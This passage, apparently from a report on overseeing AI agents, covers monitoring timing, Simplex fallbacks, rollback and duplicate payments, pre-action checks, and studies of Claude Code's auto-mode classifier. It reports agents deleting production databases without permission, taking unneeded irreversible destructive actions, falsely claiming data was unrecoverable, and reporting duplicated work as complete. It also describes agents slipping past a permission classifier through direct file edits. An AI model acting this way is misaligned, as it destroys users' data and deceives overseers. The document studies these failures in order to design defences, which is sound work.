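The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 is much better documented than most agent incidents. Its timeline shows how a system can detect something early and still warn a person too late. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a modified Volvo under computer control struck a woman who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March. An operator sat in the driver's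 seat. The road was dry and had street lighting.

The woman, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's finding that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describe the last seconds in more detail.

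| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | It repeatedly changes its classification of the object and restarts its tracking each time, so it doesn't register that she is moving into the car's path |
| 1.5 seconds | It treats her as a stationary obstacle partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| Shortly afterwards | It identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandons the plan |
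| 1.2 seconds | It recognises an emergency, with the car travelling at about 40 miles per hour |
| 0.2 seconds | It alerts the operator that it is slowing the car, and she takes the wheel |

After the first detection, the system took 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds to recognise an emergency and another second to alert the operator. This left her 0.2 seconds, less than 4% of the total.

A rough calculation shows how much time she would have needed. A driver who reacts after *r* seconds and then brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* can stop before the point of impact if the warning comes at least

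*r* + *v* / (2*a*)

seconds before the car would reach that point at its current speed. At 40 miles per hour *v* is 17.9 metres per second. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 2.8 seconds. Automatic braking with no reaction time needs about 1.3. On these assumptions, the first detection came early enough for an attentive person to stop the car, but the alert came far too late for anyone. By the time the system recognised the emergency, even immediate full braking would have fallen slightly short of stopping the car, though it would have made the impact much slower.

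*Blind Spot* reports that the car didn't brake hard on its own because Uber's developers had disabled the test system's emergency steering and braking, which had behaved erratically. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also off whenever the computer was driving. Uber relied on an attentive operator to intervene. This avoided the risk of the car braking hard for no reason, but it left a person watching for a rare event as the last safeguard.

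The safety driver wasn't watching the road. Fortune (2019) reports that she was looking at a video on a mobile device, and that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two safety drivers in each test car to one. A person who waits for a system's alert needs it to come in time, and Uber's alert didn't replace the need to watch the road.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The claim is Uber's own, but four seconds would have been enough by the calculation above. The improvement came from interpreting the sensor data sooner and letting the car act on it without waiting for the operator.

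### Handing control to a simple backup

A car usually approaches an obstacle gradually, so a machine has time to brake. Engineers have built a general method around having this time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the method, which became known as the Simplex architecture. It lets a system use a powerful program that nobody can fully verify by keeping a simple, reliable one as a backup.

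The University of Illinois' slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, describe a system with three parts: a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable, a simple fallback that is highly reliable but performs less well, and a safety check that decides which of them controls the output. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that this design combines the safety of the simple algorithm with the features of the complex one.

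Sorting a list is an easy example. A company wants to use a fast sorting program that may contain mistakes. It keeps a protected copy of the original list, runs the fast program, and checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that the company has proved correct sorts the protected copy. The final list is always right, whatever the fast program does. The check only tests whether the list is correct, so the company doesn't have to predict the fast program's mistakes.

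Sorting is convenient because nothing happens until someone uses the result. A physical process keeps changing while its controller runs, so the monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the process safe. Let *x* be the current state and *R* the set of all states from which the backup can do this. Let Δ be the time until the monitor's next opportunity to switch. The complex controller may stay in charge only if

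every state it could reach from *x* within Δ is in *R*.

Suppose a controller fills a tank that overflows at 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, the monitor checks the level every second, and the backup takes five seconds to close the valve. Up to 2 litres can flow in between checks and up to 10 more while the valve closes, so the monitor must switch to the backup once the level is above 88 litres. A monitor that raised an alarm only at 100 litres would detect every overflow, but too late to prevent it.

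Setting the threshold requires knowing how fast things can go wrong. If someone installs a pump that delivers 4 litres per second, the old threshold no longer protects the tank, and the monitor has to switch at 76 litres instead.

Sha calls the approach *forward recovery*. The backup doesn't restore an earlier state, but takes the system from its present state to a safe one. For this to work, a design needs:

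- a state that the monitor can measure reliably, such as the water level;
- a known boundary between states that the backup can handle and states that it can't;
- a limit on how far the system can move between two checks;
- a backup that is simple enough to verify and ready to take over immediately;
- a switch that the complex program can't disable or override.

When these conditions are met, the timing condition holds by design, because the engineers choose the threshold to leave enough time. No person has to judge an alarm before the switch, so the timing condition does not include *j*. A false alarm reduces performance somewhat while the simple program is in control, but this is usually less disruptive than stopping everything.

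### Agent tasks with a safe fallback

Some agent tasks, such as the gradual release of software, come close to meeting these requirements. Suppose an agent prepares a new version of an online shop, and the harness sends 1% of visitors to it while a monitor measures the share of orders that fail. If failures increase, a simple program sends everyone back to the old version. If the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour, the new version can't process any, and the switch takes five minutes, the shop loses about one order, compared with 83 if all visitors had used the new version. But the old version has to remain usable, and it won't be if the agent has also changed the database so that only the new version can read it.

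Spending is another example, because a monitor can measure the total exactly. If an agent has a budget of €1,000 and can spend at most €50 at a time, the monitor must stop it once it has spent more than €950. If ten purchases can be in progress at once, the limit drops to €500. This guarantees that the agent stays within its budget, but doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong things.

Writing code in a separate copy of a project is also suitable, because the untouched original serves as a backup and people can discard the copy at any time. The protection ends if the agent can act outside the copy, as the PocketOS agent could.

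Many other tasks have no boundary that an agent approaches gradually. An email to the wrong recipient is harmless until the agent sends it, and the recipient may read it a moment later. In research and writing there may be nothing suitable to measure, since no instrument shows how close an analysis is to a false conclusion. These tasks may also lack a simple backup. No small, verified program can finish a legal brief when the agent goes wrong, so a person has to take over and needs time to understand the work.

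Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either. If the monitor halts an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, both databases may be left incomplete. The designers would need a tested procedure for finishing or reversing the move from any point at which the agent might stop.

In Simplex terms, PocketOS was in danger as soon as the agent had the token, because the agent could then, in one step, delete the production database and leave PocketOS with no recent backup it could restore by itself. A Simplex monitor would have had to take control at that moment, before the agent had damaged anything. A narrower token would not have allowed the deletion, a check on the request could have blocked it, and a delayed deletion would have kept the data recoverable while someone responded.

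## Whether a detected error can be corrected

The argument's fourth premise is that someone can correct the error if the monitor raises the right alarm, a person judges it correctly, and there is still time to act. Whether they can depends largely on where the error's effects are. Some effects are in the agent's own text, such as a false statement that its plan relies on. Others are in systems the operator controls, such as a company database, or outside the operator's control, such as an email in a customer's inbox.

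### Five ways to respond

*Stopping* ends the run. *Retrying* repeats an action that seems to have failed. *Replanning* has the agent choose a different way to continue from where it is. *Rollback* restores an earlier saved state of the agent's text, the systems it works on, or both. *Compensation* is a new action that offsets an effect that rollback can't undo, such as a refund for a wrong charge.

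The run in which an agent renamed its account "Alex Turner" illustrates how much each response could leave uncorrected, although nobody tried any of them in that run.

| Response | What would happen | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The harness ends the waiting | The false name and the missing repository |
| Retrying | The agent sends its message again | The false name, and a second message to the wrong colleague |
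| Replanning | The agent sends a reminder | The false name, and the belief that Alex has the question |
| Rollback of the agent's text | The agent returns to the point before the renaming | The false name and the misdirected message |
| Rollback of the chat system | An administrator restores last night's copy | The agent's false belief (and everyone loses today's messages) |
| Compensation | Someone renames the account and sends a correction | Anything colleagues did because of the false name |

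A full correction usually takes more than one of these, and restoring only one part can create a new mismatch. For example, rolling back only the chat system would leave the agent waiting for an answer to a message that no longer exists.

### Replanning with the same false belief

Wang and colleagues examined what happened to errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. All but seven of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form recording where the earliest fault behind the failure entered, whether anything in the run contradicted the error, and how the agents responded.

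In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In principle, this left plenty of time for a correction.

| What the annotation found | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error was present before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 |
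| An agent received the evidence and never mentioned it | 41 |
| Something flagged a deviation | 29 (31%) |
| A response followed | 34 |
| The response removed part of the faulty state | 4 |
| The response removed all of it | 0 |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence (88%), an agent had the evidence but did nothing with it. In one, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

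Detection often failed to help because the agents usually responded by retrying or replanning. A replan changes the next action, but the model writes the new plan from the same text as the old one, including the belief that caused the problem. Wang and colleagues describe loops that recurred in a different form for this reason. In the Alex Turner run, an alarm about the long wait might have led the agent to send a reminder, but probably to the same wrong colleague, since nothing in its text indicated that Alex had never received the question.

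Rolling back the agent's text removes the mistaken belief, but the agent may form it again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. For instance, in some of the systems, a manager that assembles a team of agents sometimes gave the team a garbled version of the task. If the team restarted with the same description, it would work on the same wrong question. In the other four runs, the error had reached shared state, which restoring the agent's own state doesn't reset.

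The study shows how corrections fail, but its finding that no response worked cannot be used to estimate how often they fail, because the sample contains only failed runs. Most runs in which agents fully corrected their errors would have succeeded and been left out. Even in the failed runs, agents sometimes repaired one mistake and then failed because of another.

The study has other limits. Nobody systematically checked the model's annotations against a human's. The existing human labels for the Who&When runs mark the decisive mistake, which can come later than the first fault. The model's choice of the first fault was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, and the researchers checked by hand only the 11 runs in which it came later than the label. The judgements about restoring state are also untested, because nobody reran the agents with the remedy in place. In at least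 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system, so the study provides almost no evidence about payments, messages or deletions.

Some runs also ended for a reason largely unrelated to the agents' reasoning. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, a model provider's content filter cut off the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An agent can't correct its work after that, even if a monitor has clearly described the error.

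### Does locating the mistake help?

A study that includes successful runs gives a better idea of how often agents recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer terminal work, and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. The agent still completed the task in 30.5% of those runs.

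In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task in 72%, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. In terminal work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this low success rate to poorer feedback, which rarely allowed agents to turn a suspicion into a confirmed repair. They call these comparisons directional because the samples were smaller, but the pattern suggests that noticing an error is neither necessary nor sufficient for correcting it.

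A simple model from Wang and colleagues shows how much recovery can matter. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 10% avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases. (The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that the chance of recovery stays the same however long an error has been spreading.)

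Correcting an error at its source requires finding the source. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in failed runs. The best accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in terminal work, but the models often came close. GPT-5.5's accuracy in software engineering rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct. An approximate location might be enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but a rollback that stops one step short would keep the mistake.

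Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect, and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, the success rates were 84.3% and 75.8%, respectively.

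This is good evidence that a trained judge can improve results, but Scout discarded the worse attempts rather than repairing any of them. Discarding an attempt is possible only when each attempt has its own disposable copy of the environment. Without such copies, an agent that made five attempts at paying a supplier could pay it five times.

Other systems return to an earlier point and continue from there. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising an agent's text doesn't undo the agent's changes to the environment. It describes an earlier method, GA-Rollback, in which an assistant model locates an error, resets the environment, replays the steps up to an earlier state, and gives the agent feedback on what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's text and its environment together, then adds a note about which assumptions proved false and what else to try. Without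 such a note, the agent would have no memory of its mistake and could repeat it. The note still has to identify the right mistake, and the harness has to be able to restore the environment.

There is still little direct evidence that alarms lead to successful repairs. CURA's alarms helped correct at most 23 of 70 failures, and only in a desktop environment that the researchers could reset.

### Paying twice after a rollback

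Once an action has affected a system outside the harness's control, restoring the agent can make matters worse. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The harness saves a checkpoint. The agent then creates a unique reference number and asks the bank to make the transfer. The bank sends the money, but then the agent crashes, and the harness restores it to the checkpoint.

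The restored text contains no trace of the payment, so the agent makes it again. Banks and other services often guard against duplicate payments by comparing reference numbers, which works if a program repeats its original request exactly. But a language model writes a new request, and this time it uses a different number. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and sends another $500. Bob now has $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

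The harness could calculate the reference from the content of the request, so that identical requests always get the same reference. But if the agent describes the first payment as "invoice 118" and the second as "payment for invoice 118", the references will differ and the bank will again treat them as two payments. If the harness used only the amount and recipient, it would catch this repeat, but it would also block a second, genuine payment of $500 to Bob.

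In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, the agent paid twice in all ten runs where the harness restored an earlier checkpoint after the payment, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the harness restores. After a rollback, another model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the recorded result instead of paying again. They have not yet tested how reliably a model can make that comparison.

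### When nobody knows whether an action happened

An agent can also repeat an action without any rollback. If it sends a payment request and gets no answer, the bank may never have received the request, the bank may still be processing it, or the payment may have gone through and the confirmation may have been lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests how nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handle this uncertainty in six simulated services.

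When the confirmation was lost, the stronger models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again, and duplicated it in 0.5% of cases. But when the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original went through.

More careful checking can't solve this in general. Suppose the agent has heard nothing about its payment request and finds no payment. The request may be lost forever, or it may still go through later. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it has to act the same way. If it waits and then resends the request, it will pay twice when the first request was delayed for longer than the wait. If it never resends, the supplier will never be paid when the first request was lost.

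Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is known. Li tested delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. With a rule to wait an hour before checking and retrying, agents completed the action exactly once in 84% of cases, and cases took about 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted an *idempotency key* (a label that lets it recognise a repeated request) and the harness attached the keys, the success rate rose to 94% and the average time fell to 1.5 minutes.

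Across a broader set of faults, offering keys on every service cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because the agents generally used them without being told. But a key only prevents a duplicate if the retry reuses it. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced a duplicate.

In 90% of the cases where the agents had duplicated an action, they reported the task as complete, so a monitor that relied on the agent's final report would miss most of these duplicates.

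*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right response also depends on when the fault occurs. In its main experiment, which used two small open models, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The paper also tests two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four workflows with faults at different moments. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent recovered, counting only tasks that it could complete without a fault.

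| Response | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Before the change, a plain retry works as well as anything else, but after it, checking before retrying helps a great deal. Keys made little difference in this comparison because most of the services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made every service in their wider set of 12 workflows recognise repeated requests, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%.

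The middle column is the most worrying for anyone who plans to halt an agent after an alarm, because a halt can also leave a change half finished. Checking first rescued only one of the four workflows, where the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and carry on from there. In another, an interrupted operation in the version-control program Git had left a lock file behind, and the retry failed because nothing had removed it. A correct diagnosis is of little use unless the agent or its overseer can make the repair and is allowed to.

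### What compensation leaves behind

If an agent has already paid Bob twice, the remaining option is to get the second payment back. Sah and colleagues distinguish effects that can be reversed, those that can only be compensated, and those that are irreversible. A payment can usually only be compensated, and a sent email is irreversible.

Compensating for an error doesn't restore the earlier state. Li counts a duplicate payment as an error even when the agent later returns the money, because "a refunded double charge was still charged." The customer may have been overdrawn for a few days before the refund. Similarly, the recipient of a confidential file still knows its contents after an apology.

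The compensating action can also go wrong. The recipient may refuse to return the money, or the agent may refund the original charge as well as the duplicate. If the agent chose the first action because of a false belief, it may also choose the wrong remedy. The deployment's designers therefore have to decide in advance which action offsets each effect and what to do if that action fails. Neither Sah and colleagues nor Li measured how well agents carry out planned compensation.

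### Why the Replit deletion was reversible

Correction can work very well when the damage is confined to restorable systems. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, said that Replit's programming agent had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent then reported that the database could not be restored. This was incorrect, and Replit spokesman Patrick Purvis said the company reversed the deletion using saved checkpoints.

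This was possible because a saved copy existed, the deletion had not destroyed it, and the database was in a system that Replit could restore. PocketOS, by contrast, had no recent backup that it could restore by itself. The Replit correction also depended on people not accepting the agent's claim about what was possible. If Lemkin had accepted it and started rebuilding the database by hand, the checkpoints would not have helped him.

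Purvis said that Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation so that it would give users more accurate information. This should help, but it is safer for operators to have and practise their own recovery procedure, because the agent that caused the damage may also be wrong about how to repair it.

Some operators set up a way to undo an agent's changes before they let it make any. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that a fixed script, rather than the agent, carry out critical steps such as updating a database. The script can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. CJ Combs, another consultant, set up a system for a cleaning company in which new records first go into a temporary store, so that an employee can undo a mistaken overwrite. Rubrik, a security company, sells a tool that takes snapshots and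 reverses an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. Rubrik's manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, warns that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

Agents don't reliably treat irreversible changes differently from reversible ones. Rahman and colleagues also searched their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent almost never acknowledged a risk. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

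## Checks before an action is carried out

A *pre-action check* holds each proposed action until a program or a person has judged it. It can prevent irreversible losses, such as the one caused by the agent that cleared a directory holding the only copy of an experiment. Because the action hasn't happened yet, there is nothing to undo and no deadline to meet, and a slow decision only delays the work. But the judge has to predict what the action would do instead of observing what it did.

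### Holding the call

A check between the PocketOS agent and Railway would have intercepted the deletion request and determined which volume it would delete, which environment used that volume, and what would happen to the backups. It would then have compared these findings with a rule, such as a ban on deleting production data, or with what the user had asked for, which was a routine task in the staging environment. It would then have allowed the deletion, blocked it or referred it to a person.

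Almost any sensible rule would have stopped the deletion if it had been applied to an accurate description of the action, but getting an accurate description is harder. The agent later reported that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, so a check that used the agent's description would have relied on the same wrong guess.

A pre-action check works only under four conditions:

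- Every route to a consequential effect passes through it. If the check covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but not file edits, an agent can often get the same result with an edit.
- The description of the action is accurate, including its target and its side effects.
- The action can't change after approval. If someone approves running a script and another program then rewrites the script, the approval covers something nobody examined.
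- Somebody has said which actions matter, because a check can't hold everything without making the agent useless.

An agent can get around a check without being malicious. When one tool fails, a capable agent tries another, which the check's designers may not have thought to cover.

### What a check can enforce

Schneider showed in 2000 that a mechanism that can only watch a program run and halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. It can't enforce a rule such as "every request eventually gets a reply", because no single step breaks that rule and so there is no definite step at which to halt. Halting would also leave the request unanswered.

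In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a mechanism can enforce more if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies both results to agents, using the example of a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A mechanism that can suppress and insert actions holds the payment back until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releases both. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the mechanism never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

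An ordinary pre-action check has to allow or block the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. Holding the payment back avoids both problems, but it works only if the agent can continue without the result. For example, if the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the agent can't write it before the payment goes through.

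Ray calls a check *sound* if nothing that breaks the rule gets through, and *transparent* if it never interferes with an agent that is following the rule. A check that blocks everything is sound but useless. Ray proves that an immediate check can meet both standards only for safety properties, and only if it can remember enough about the run to tell when the next action would break the rule.

One of Ray's example rules limits how much an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day. With a limit of €500, a small *automaton* can enforce it. An automaton is a machine that keeps a state and updates it after each event. Here the state is a list of totals, with *s*ₖ for the amount already paid to recipient *k* today. When the agent proposes to pay *v* euros to *k*, the automaton

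- allows the payment if *s*ₖ + *v* ≤ 500, and adds *v* to *s*ₖ;
- otherwise blocks it and leaves *s*ₖ unchanged.

| Proposed payment | Recipient's total if allowed | Decision | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 to Ana | €300 | Allow | Ana 300 |
| €400 to Ben | €400 | Allow | Ana 300, Ben 400 |
| €250 to Ana | €550 | Block | Ana 300, Ben 400 |
| €200 to Ana | €500 | Allow | Ana 500, Ben 400 |
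| €1 to Ana | €501 | Block | Ana 500, Ben 400 |

No single payment in the table is above the limit, so a check without memory would have allowed all five. The automaton must also count only the payments it allowed. If it had added the blocked €250 to Ana's total, it would have wrongly blocked the €200 that followed.

The guarantee depends on the facts the automaton receives. If Ana has two bank accounts and the harness treats them as two recipients, she can receive €1,000. If the agent can change the date, it can reset the totals, so Ray's version takes the date from a trusted clock. Another of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The list is easy to check, but deciding whether a message contains personal data requires interpretation, and any judge will sometimes get it wrong.

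### Fixed rules

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same answer every time, and an agent can't persuade it to make an exception. Ray lists several such systems, including AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. *VIGIL* (2026) adds rules about the order and history of tool calls. It translates each decision into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If they can't, the solver's output identifies the call that broke the rule.

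The evaluation of *VIGIL* used 152 labelled runs and 216 runs of real *skills*, which are packages of instructions for agents. Recall was 95.8% and precision was 89.6%. VIGIL also found 34 confirmed violations, one of which came from a defect in an NVIDIA specification that its maintainer has acknowledged. These results are strong, but they measure how well the system enforces rules that somebody has already written.

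Many rules people want can't be written in a form that a harness enforces. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often put security rules in an instruction file called CLAUDE.md. The model reads this file but may not follow it, whereas the harness blocks any call that a permission setting forbids. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that the built-in permission controls could cover only 16.6% of such rules, and human labels suggest the true share is lower. A permission setting can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect the content of what the agent commits.

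### A model as the judge

A language model can apply rules that nobody could write as patterns. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode* for Claude Code, in which a model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode works and gives error rates.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The harness automatically allows read-only tools, such as file searches, and anything the user's own narrow settings permit. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change to the code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

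The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

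The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. One covers an agent that gets an authentication error and starts searching through files for other access tokens, which is very close to what the PocketOS agent reportedly did. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness returns the decisions to the user.

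Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore confirmed about 89% of the dangerous actions that the first had flagged, and about 5% of the harmless ones. Like a second check on CURA's alarms, it filters out false alarms but also lets some real dangers through. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%.

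A false alarm does less harm here than in a monitor-only design. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session, a 0.4% false-alarm rate produces an average of 0.8 false blocks. The agent usually responds to a false block by trying another approach, so nobody has to review it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a *pull request* (a set of proposed changes to the code) hasn't clearly authorised a forced update that overwrites the project's history. Making the classifier better at identifying dangerous commands wouldn't prevent such a mistake, because the mistake comes from misjudging what the user meant.

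### People and the classifier

Permission prompts let the user, who knows best what they meant, check an action before it is carried out. But people who face many prompts tend to stop reading them, a form of the overreliance found in other automated settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

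Anthropic tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The auto mode classifier then judged the same commands.

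| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both judges would have added very little, since together they blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss some of the same commands. The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

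The test is clearly limited because the testers weren't working on their own code and wouldn't suffer if they approved a harmful command. People who guard a production database may be more careful. The published results also don't give the classifier's false-alarm rate in this test. They do show that requiring a person to click on a permission prompt doesn't by itself guarantee protection.

Anthropic published the test to support a change to its own product. In the same post, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and described the change as good for both safety and productivity. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

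Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

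In another test the company commissioned, no attempt to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of individual prompts. Many of those plan rejections probably reflect preferences rather than danger. But if people read plans and approve commands without reading them, it makes sense to ask them about the plan and leave most commands to an automatic check.

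### Ambiguous permission

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the four kinds of task were cleaning up branches (parallel versions of the code), cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects the action could affect, and how risky the environment was.

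The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 115 of those, or 81%. The counts in Machine Heart's summary let readers separate the misses by cause.

| Actions | Total | Unauthorised | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits the classifier never examined | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier examined | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
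| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

In 44% of the misses, the action never went through the check. When the expected command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the underlying files directly, which the harness allowed as ordinary changes within the project. This happened most in the task of removing old files, where the miss rate was 92.9%. A better classifier could have caught these edits only if the harness had sent them to it.

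The classifier also missed most of the unauthorised actions that it examined, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The test was deliberately difficult. An action on the right object and one on its neighbour can look nearly the same, and the user's request may not make clear which one was meant. Actions that affected many objects were somewhat easier to catch. Machine Heart reports a miss rate of 94.4% when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the broadest group.

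Ji and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of action. In the August test, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier missed 11% of them. Anthropic's 52 real cases were harder, since the agent was usually trying to help and had gone too far. The 128 requests were harder still because they were designed to make it unclear what was permitted. The classifier has also changed since Ji and colleagues tested it. After Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It is not known whether the classifier would now do better on ambiguous requests.

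A check that relies on the user's consent can also be too permissive when the consent is explicit. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access different defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call in the study that the user had told the agent to make. That may be what the user wants, but it offers little protection against the user's own mistakes. However, according to its August post, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

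### What a command doesn't reveal

A judge can also have too little information to decide correctly. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean", which runs whatever instructions a project's build file, the Makefile, lists under that name. The command deletes rebuildable temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. The user's request and the agent's command are identical in both, so a judge that reads only these can't tell the projects apart.

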